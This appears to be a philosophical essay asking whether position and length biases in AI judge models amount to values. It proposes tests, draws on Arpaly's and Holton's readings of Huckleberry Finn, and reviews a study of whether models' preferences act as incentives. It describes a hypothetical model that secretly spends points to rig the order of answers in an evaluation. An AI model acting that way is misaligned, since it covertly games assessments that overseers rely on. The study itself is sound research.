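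The judges thus often revised their verdicts, as one would expect if they did not value first place or length. But the analysis compared the two answers as well as naming the bias, so a judge could have changed its verdict because of a better argument about their content. Yang and colleagues measured whether the new verdicts were right, not whether the judges regarded the old ones as biased. In the length test, the correct answer was also a bare number while the wrong one included working, so a judge might have chosen the wrong answer because it valued an explanation.

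### An experiment that would fill the gap

A direct test would begin by measuring the bias. The tester needs judges that favour the first position, judges that favour the second and judges that favour neither, which probably means avoiding the thinking models that Li and colleagues found nearly immune. Reversed verdicts are still easy to find in older open-weight models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that, across judges from four model families, verdicts reversed for 55.4% of pairs when the order was swapped. Chance alone would not produce so many, because a judge that picks X with probability p in either order, and whose two verdicts are independent, reverses with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%.

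The tester would run each pair several times in both orders to separate reversals caused by order from random ones. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that rerunning a model this way can reveal bias in a single decision, which is impossible with a person.

Next, in a new conversation, the tester would ask the judge which position it favours and how often its verdicts reverse when the answers are swapped, then ask the same questions about AI judges in general. If the judge's answers about itself match its own record no better than its general answers do, its self-description is only a general claim about AI judges.

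The tester would then show the judge two of its own conflicting verdicts, with the reasons it gave, and ask what it makes of them. The judge cannot stand by both, so its dropping one of them proves little. What matters is how it accounts for the conflict:

- It retracts if it calls the influence of order a mistake.
- It reinterprets if it says, for example, that the answers were about equally good and it had to pick one.
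- It defends the bias if it says that an answer deserves to win because it came first.

A model that defended one of the answers on its merits would not be defending the bias. A model's reinterpretation of the bias might be true, and the tester could check it by offering a tie as an option or by slightly improving one answer.

The test also needs two controls. In one, the tester shows the judge a pair on which it was consistent, but with a forged verdict for the other order that makes it appear to have reversed itself. If the judge attributes 90% of its real reversals and 80% of the forged ones to position bias, most of these admissions are a response to being challenged. In the other control, the tester presents the judge's real verdicts as another model's. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick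 with an earlier answer presented as its own, but not with one presented as another model's. A judge might likewise defend a verdict because it was presented as its own, regardless of the order of the answers.

The same procedure would work for length, with padded answers in place of swapped ones. *JudgeProfile* (2026) has already used the choices of 19 judges to estimate how much weight each gives to various attributes of an answer. A tester could ask each of those judges how much weight it gives to length and how much it should give, then show it a padded answer that it preferred.

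If the judge backed down, that would be weak evidence that it doesn't value first place, because most of the models Wu tested gave way under mild pressure even when no one had shown them a mistake. Since models give way so easily, it would be stronger evidence that the judge does value first place if it defended itself, especially if it kept doing so when the tester disagreed and also objected to having its verdicts averaged over both orders.

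## Whether isolation shows that a disposition is not a value

Imagine that testers run this experiment on a judge with a strong lean towards the first answer. It never calls first place a merit, never says it cares about order, and withdraws every verdict that order reversed. Most people would conclude that the model does not value first place. Their reasoning might go like this:

1. The model stably favours options by their position.
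2. None of its judgments, reasons or self-descriptions supports this.
3. A disposition counts as valuing only if enough of its bearer's judgments, reasons and self-descriptions support it.
4. So the model does not value what comes first.

The premises show only that this disposition is not a case of valuing. The model could still value the first position through some other state, so the argument also assumes that the disposition is the only sign of such a state. That assumption seems reasonable for existing models, because no other sign appeared in the experiments described so far.

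### The first two premises

Premise 1 holds for some models on some tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, showed a much stronger bias when comparing news summaries than when comparing chat answers. The argument can be limited to one model on one task. This barely weakens it, since a bias that appeared only sometimes would be an even weaker candidate for a value.

Even a very stable disposition is only weak evidence of a value. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly describes Steve, a teacher who has not missed a class in 26 years. His record looks like devotion to his students, but if he would have been just as reliable managing children in an unsafe fireworks factory, it shows only a blind work ethic. Arpaly concludes that regular behaviour is evidence of what someone cares about, but that other facts can override this evidence.

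Premise 2 covers everything the model would say, but the evidence for it comes mainly from judges' explanations of their verdicts. The premise remains partly an assumption until testers ask judges directly whether appearing first makes an answer better.

Premise 2 is only that a biased judge has no support for favouring an option because of its position. An opponent might object that the judge does have support for its choice, since it gives reasons every time and, on the indifference reading, also judges the options equal. But neither the reasons nor the judgment of equality supports favouring an option because of its position, so both are compatible with premise 2.

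### Two routes to the third premise

Surface theorists, who think that valuing is having enough of the characteristic dispositions, can defend premise 3 by appealing to how many dispositions valuing requires. Jahn and Beck call an account of an attitude thin if it requires only one disposition to act, and thick if it requires many. Their surface account is thick, so a tendency to favour the first option is not enough on its own to count as valuing.

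Dispositions are hard to count, because a tendency to pick the first answer, the first hotel room and the first portfolio could count as three. An example from Gilbert Ryle, which Schwitzgebel quotes, suggests counting kinds of response instead. Someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin tells people so, objects when they deny it, skates warily, shudders and imagines disasters, which are several kinds of response to one fact. A model that picks the first answer, room and portfolio is responding in only one way, even though the lists differ.

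This defence doesn't quite support premise 3 as worded, though. The surface account requires behavioural, emotional and deliberative dispositions. Someone could have many of all three kinds, including a habit of giving a friend's needs extra weight, without ever judging that the friend matters or describing herself as caring.

Layer theorists, who think valuing is an inner state that represents something as valuable, will say that nothing in the model represents being first that way. Whether isolation shows this depends on how strictly they define representation. For Gary Watson, whom Jahn and Beck discuss, people's values are the principles and ends that they would say define a good life when calm and undeceived. By this standard, a model that would never include being first among those principles and ends does not value it.

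Other theorists allow representations to stay hidden. Jahn and Beck describe a teacher who readily says that girls and boys can be equally good at maths but consistently overestimates the boys. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take beliefs to be stored representations. On their view, the teacher has two conflicting beliefs, one that she uses when she deliberates and one that guides how she treats her students. A judge model might likewise hold that only content matters but also store a representation that first answers are better, which it can use only when giving verdicts.

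The best reply is that a hidden representation has to explain something. The teacher's second belief explains why she overestimates boys, underestimates girls and has to force herself to show appreciation for the girls' skills. A second belief in the judge would explain only one bias, which backward-only attention and training data may explain without it. Too low a standard for representing something as valuable would also count too many biases as values. Fein and colleagues found a direction inside reward models that tracked length and affected the score. If raising a score were enough to represent length as valuable, every such bias in a reward model would be a value.

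Premise 3 is false on some accounts of valuing. Rossi et al. argue that to value something is to have a sentiment towards it, and that there are as many ways of valuing as there are types of sentiment. A sentiment could exist without any supporting judgment. On this account the model may still not value first place, but this would be because it has no sentiment towards it, and testing for a sentiment is much harder than checking the model's statements.

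### Huckleberry Finn

An episode in Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn* gives another reason to doubt premise 3. Huck, a white boy from slave-owning Missouri, is rafting down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes that he is wronging Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two slave hunters ask him whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck cannot bring himself to betray Jim and says that the man is white, then reproaches himself for being too weak to do right.

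Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, points out that all of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in, and only a feeling holds him back. When Jim calls Huck his only friend, Huck loses his resolve, and soon afterwards he feels sick. Bennett calls this feeling sympathy and insists that it is not a judgment about what one ought to do.

On Bennett's reading, Huck's tendency to protect Jim meets the definition of an isolated regularity. His moral judgments oppose it, he has no argument for it, and he describes it as a weakness. Premise 3 would then imply that Huck does not value Jim's safety, although he seems to care about it a great deal.

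Arpaly considers two explanations of why Huck helps Jim. The first is that some blind mechanism makes him help, like the human tendency to favour animals with big eyes. In that case he would not be acting for a reason and would deserve no praise. The second is that Huck, in the company of someone who shares his language, knowledge and superstitions, comes to see Jim as a person like himself without ever putting this into words. He even apologises to Jim, which his society would find unthinkable. Huck would then be protecting Jim because Jim is a person, which is a good moral reason even though Huck doesn't recognise it as one.

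Position bias looks more like the blind mechanism, even though a biased judge meets a minimum condition for acting for a reason. In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton says that acting for a reason requires at least that one would have acted differently if the reason had been different. A biased judge's verdict does change when a different answer comes first.

Arpaly's three rough signs of concern separate the cases better: what someone feels about a thing, how readily she notices what bears on it, and how much it takes to stop her acting for its sake. Huck feels sick at the thought of betraying Jim, notices how alike they are, and protects him despite a conscience that torments him. We might expect a judge that cared about first place to remark on which answer came first, or to object to a layout where no answer came first. Several judges in *Tampered ML* wrote more when the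 sound design came second, but they wrote about the designs rather than their order.

Huck's concern is therefore disconnected from his moral judgments but not from the rest of his mind. In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) allow for this by defining the beliefs and desires behind an action as integrated to the extent that they are deep and do not conflict with the person's other deep states. Premise 3 could be revised along these lines, so that a disposition counts as valuing only if enough of its bearer's other states fit with it, whether those are judgments, feelings, plans or habits of attention. Huck's concern would meet this condition. But premise 2 would then have to be that position bias lacks all of these connections, and testers have looked mainly at the verbal ones.

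*Huck Finn, Aristotle, and Anti-Intellectualism in Moral Psychology* (2012) argues that Huck is blameless for lacking the belief that he should help Jim, but does not deserve praise without it. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects this and argues that many everyday moral responses to other people do not depend on such beliefs. The dispute is about praise, so one could accept the first view and still think that Huck cares about Jim.

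Holton doubts that Huck's judgments all oppose protecting Jim. In a line Twain later added to the episode for public readings, Huck says he couldn't tell whether he was doing right or wrong. Huck also knows that he and Jim trust each other, which gives him some reason to think that protecting Jim is good. If his judgments partly support his concern for Jim, he is not a clear counterexample to premise 3.

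Arpaly has replied that her argument does not depend on reading Twain correctly. An invented boy with no such doubts would support it just as well, if such a boy is psychologically possible. Holton does not claim to prove that he is impossible, but thinks he would be surprising enough to need a special explanation. If Holton is right, isolation from judgment is good evidence that someone doesn't care, but not proof.

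Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, questions whether Huck's concern is as deep as Arpaly thinks. Late in the novel, Huck joins Tom Sawyer in turning Jim's escape from a locked cabin into a game that lasts weeks. Rats bite Jim repeatedly, and he badly damages his teeth on a piece of brass that the boys have hidden in his food. Huck is pleased with how well the trick worked. His earlier sympathy for Jim had not extended to Jim's wife and children. Clarke concludes that Huck probably never sees Jim as a person in Arpaly's sense. This objection relies on something like the wider version of premise 3, because its evidence is that Huck's concern was missing in situations where a real concern for Jim should have shown itself.

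### Caring without words

Valuing someone does not require the ability to describe what one values. Animals and infants lack that ability, but a dog whose owner has died may search the house, wait at the door and refuse food. A man who has lost his speech after a stroke may still brighten whenever his daughter comes in.

A defender of the original premise could reply that silence is evidence against a value only in something able to speak. Language models constantly evaluate things in words, so their silence about first place is stronger evidence against a value than a dog's silence about its owner. But articulate people can also fail to mention what they care about. In another of Arpaly's examples, Lisa may care deeply about Todd while thinking that she shouldn't, or without knowing that she does. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes a popular family of views on which people can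 have true values and cares that they neither endorse nor know about.

An animal that cannot speak can still have values, but not all its habits are values. A dog that always eats from the left-hand bowl need not care about the left. Its attachment to its owner shows in searching, waiting and distress, whereas its preference for the left shows only at mealtimes. The wider premise explains this difference without requiring speech. Under that premise, a language model's values must show whatever connections the model is capable of. For now, the evidence has to come mainly from what models notice, plan and judge.

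### What the contrast leaves open

Even if this revised argument succeeds, it does not show that integration is what distinguishes valuing in general. Its premise is that valuing requires integration, which leaves open whether integration is enough. Position bias also differs from clear cases of valuing in several ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters.

Before his depression, Barak's judgments supported his devotion to Abby. He aimed to keep the relationship going well and put effort into it. Presumably he would have stayed devoted if someone had called his devotion a mistake. The position-biased judge differs from him on all these points.

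Position bias lacks an aim, which is clearest when it is compared with a language agent that *AI Wellbeing* describes. The agent's goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party in a simulated town, so it met every resident, invited them and asked which activities they would like. Without the goal, it would be hard to explain what those conversations had in common. Position bias does not lead a model to take different steps toward one end in this way. A disposition can also serve an aim without being part of how one describes oneself. Holton points out that cyclists begin a turn by briefly steering the opposite way, usually without knowing it. This habit serves an aim, although most cyclists would deny having the habit.

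The evidence on whether a model will give anything up for these biases is mixed. In the hotel study, Llama 3.3 70B accepted a worse price for the first room, but the user would have paid it, and the model had no opportunity to give something up to change the list.

A judge may also drop a position-biased verdict when someone challenges it. But the models in Wu's study gave up ordinary preferences about content just as readily, so this doesn't distinguish position bias from those preferences.

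The weakness of a lean also doesn't show that it isn't a value. Arpaly describes a philanthropist who gives to a charity that wakes her with a phone call on a Sunday morning, but only if her credit card is close to the bed. Arpaly thinks the woman gives for moral reasons but doesn't care very much. Similarly, a lean that decides only close comparisons could be a weak value, if it had the right connections to the rest of the model.

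### Changing one feature at a time

Imaginary models can have one feature without another, even where real models have both or neither. The table compares three such imaginary models with an ordinary biased judge.

| Model | Favours first options | Judgments support this | Pursues first place at a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased judge | Yes | No | No |
| Admirer | No | Yes | No |
| Silent payer | Yes | No | Yes |
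| Reciter | Yes | Only in words | No |

The admirer says that first answers deserve to win and that it cares about order, but it always judges answers by their content. A layer theorist might treat these statements as evidence of a value, as with Barak during his depression. But Barak used to act on his devotion, and his depression explains why he stopped. The admirer has never acted on what it says, even when the answers were almost equally good. Unless something explains this, its praise for first place seems as isolated as the biased judge's position bias.

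The silent payer has a budget of points and spends some of them, without mentioning it, to have its favourite answer listed first. This might only be a way to help that answer win, if a second model known to favour first answers will pick the winner. A tester could rule this out by telling the silent payer that the winner is already settled. If it still spends points, and finds another way to move the answer to first place when the tester blocks that, having the answer listed first seems to be a goal in itself.

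Philosophers would probably disagree about whether the model values first place. It easily meets the thin definition of desire. But Jahn and Beck cite Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. The payments show only that the model has the disposition, and in that respect it resembles Quinn's radioman.

Huck also makes sacrifices to do something he does not endorse, yet it is much easier to believe that he cares. This seems to be because Huck has feelings about Jim and, on Arpaly's reading, has come to see him as a person, while nothing similar lies behind the radioman's urge. Making sacrifices to pursue something therefore seems to count as valuing it only if the person has some further connection to it, though that connection need not be a judgment.

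Developers could create the reciter by training a biased judge to say that first answers deserve to win because confident writers submit early. It might then pass all four tests of isolation. A tester could check whether this reason supports the model's lean toward first answers by telling it that a coin toss decided the order. The reason would no longer apply, so a model that really held it should lean less. The reciter would lean as much as before and repeat its justification. This test applies Stich's idea of inferential integration by checking whether the stated reason combines with new information.

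Coming from training doesn't by itself make the reciter's justification empty. Huck's acceptance of slavery came from his upbringing, and Holton quotes Twain's view that early education can train a conscience to approve of anything. But Huck reasons from that acceptance to the conclusion that he is wronging Miss Watson, feels guilty and gets into the canoe. The reciter's justification has no comparable effects.

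We could test more directly whether integration is enough to make a disposition a value by looking at a model with stable choices and judgments that really support them, but no tendency to pursue what it chooses. Some existing models may come close.

### Preferences that did not work as incentives

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, June 2026) tested whether the outcomes that models choose also motivate them. Seven models chose between pairs of outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and enacting policies. Zhou and Ackerman showed each pair in both orders and, like Mazeika and colleagues, fitted a separate utility ranking to each model's choices in each area.

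On average, the rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices the researchers held back. Some were easy to predict, because a model that prefers to save more people is predictable when the numbers differ a lot. But choices between policies involve no such numbers, and the rankings still predicted 92.1% of those on average.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt stated that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. This outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models compared the texts without seeing the promise. They read each pair in both orders, which was a useful precaution because one of them was Claude Haiku 4.5.

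If the preferred outcomes had worked as incentives, the texts written for them should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The tenth of pairs with the widest gap in utility had the highest win rate, 57.3%, but the win rate did not rise steadily as the gap grew. Letting the models reason before writing essays did not produce an advantage either.

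The models were able to write better. When the prompt urged them to make every effort, their texts won 76.8% of the time against texts written without the plea, and 25 of the 28 combinations showed a reliable improvement. Telling a model that it was world-class at the task, instead of skilled, gave a win rate of 61.2%. When a sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the texts won only 40.5% of the time against texts written with no sponsor.

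Urging effort made essays about 17 words longer and incident reports about 66 words longer, and the panel tended to prefer longer texts, so length bias may have inflated the effect. Length probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since a separate model also found deeper arguments in the essays and more concrete action items in the reports. The panel also declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between preferred and dispreferred outcomes, so it could have missed a very small improvement.

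Zhou and Ackerman conclude that methods like theirs do not find desires that motivate models the way similar preferences might motivate an animal. Their evidence is mainly about how well the models wrote. They note that Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and when they refused requests, but that the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

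The models' behavior might also be excused, for example if they did not believe in the sponsor. Schwitzgebel accepts some excuses of this kind. If Ryle's skater fails to warn others because the sun keeps him from seeing them, this doesn't count against his believing that the ice is thin. But Schwitzgebel would reject an excuse that made the claim about belief useless. Disbelief in the sponsor is a reasonable excuse because a tester could check it, but it fits poorly with the effect of harmful outcomes, unless harmful words alone were enough to make the models write worse.

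If no such excuse works, these models consistently choose to save more lives but do not write any better when lives depend on it. Zhou and Ackerman did not ask the models to justify their choices, though the models would presumably say that saving 60 people is better than saving one. These preferences are much better integrated than position bias, since they respond to the content of the options and are consistent with one another across thousands of choices. But they do not make the models try harder, which is one of the main effects of valuing something. It is probably more accurate to describe when these preferences guide the models and when they don't than to say simply that the models do or do not value saving lives.

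### Length and detail as a closer comparison

Length bias is a better contrast case than position bias because it is more like a value. The model's judgments partly support it, and it can shape the model's writing as well as its verdicts. The preferences in Zhou and Ackerman's study are almost the reverse, since they probably had more support in the models' judgments but did not change the quality of the models' writing.

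An even closer comparison would be between a judge model's preference for detail and its preference for length. Both may come from the same training. The main difference is that the model would endorse adding detail but not padding. A tester could match their strength by choosing examples in which the detailed answer and the padded answer each beat a plain answer 70% of the time.

It would be circular to say that the model values detail because it endorses detail, then use this as evidence that endorsement is what makes a preference a value. The tester would need to look at behaviour other than endorsement. For example, the tester could give the model a limited number of edits to improve a draft and see whether it uses them to add examples, add filler or correct mistakes.

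Suppose the model's verdicts favored detail and length equally strongly, but only the preference for detail carried over to the editing task. Knowing which preferences the model endorses would then help to predict what it does in new situations, which is one of the main reasons to ask what someone values. If the model instead used as many edits on filler as on examples, its endorsement of detail would have made no difference to how it edits. Anyone who still thought that it valued detail but not length would need to defend that distinction on other grounds.
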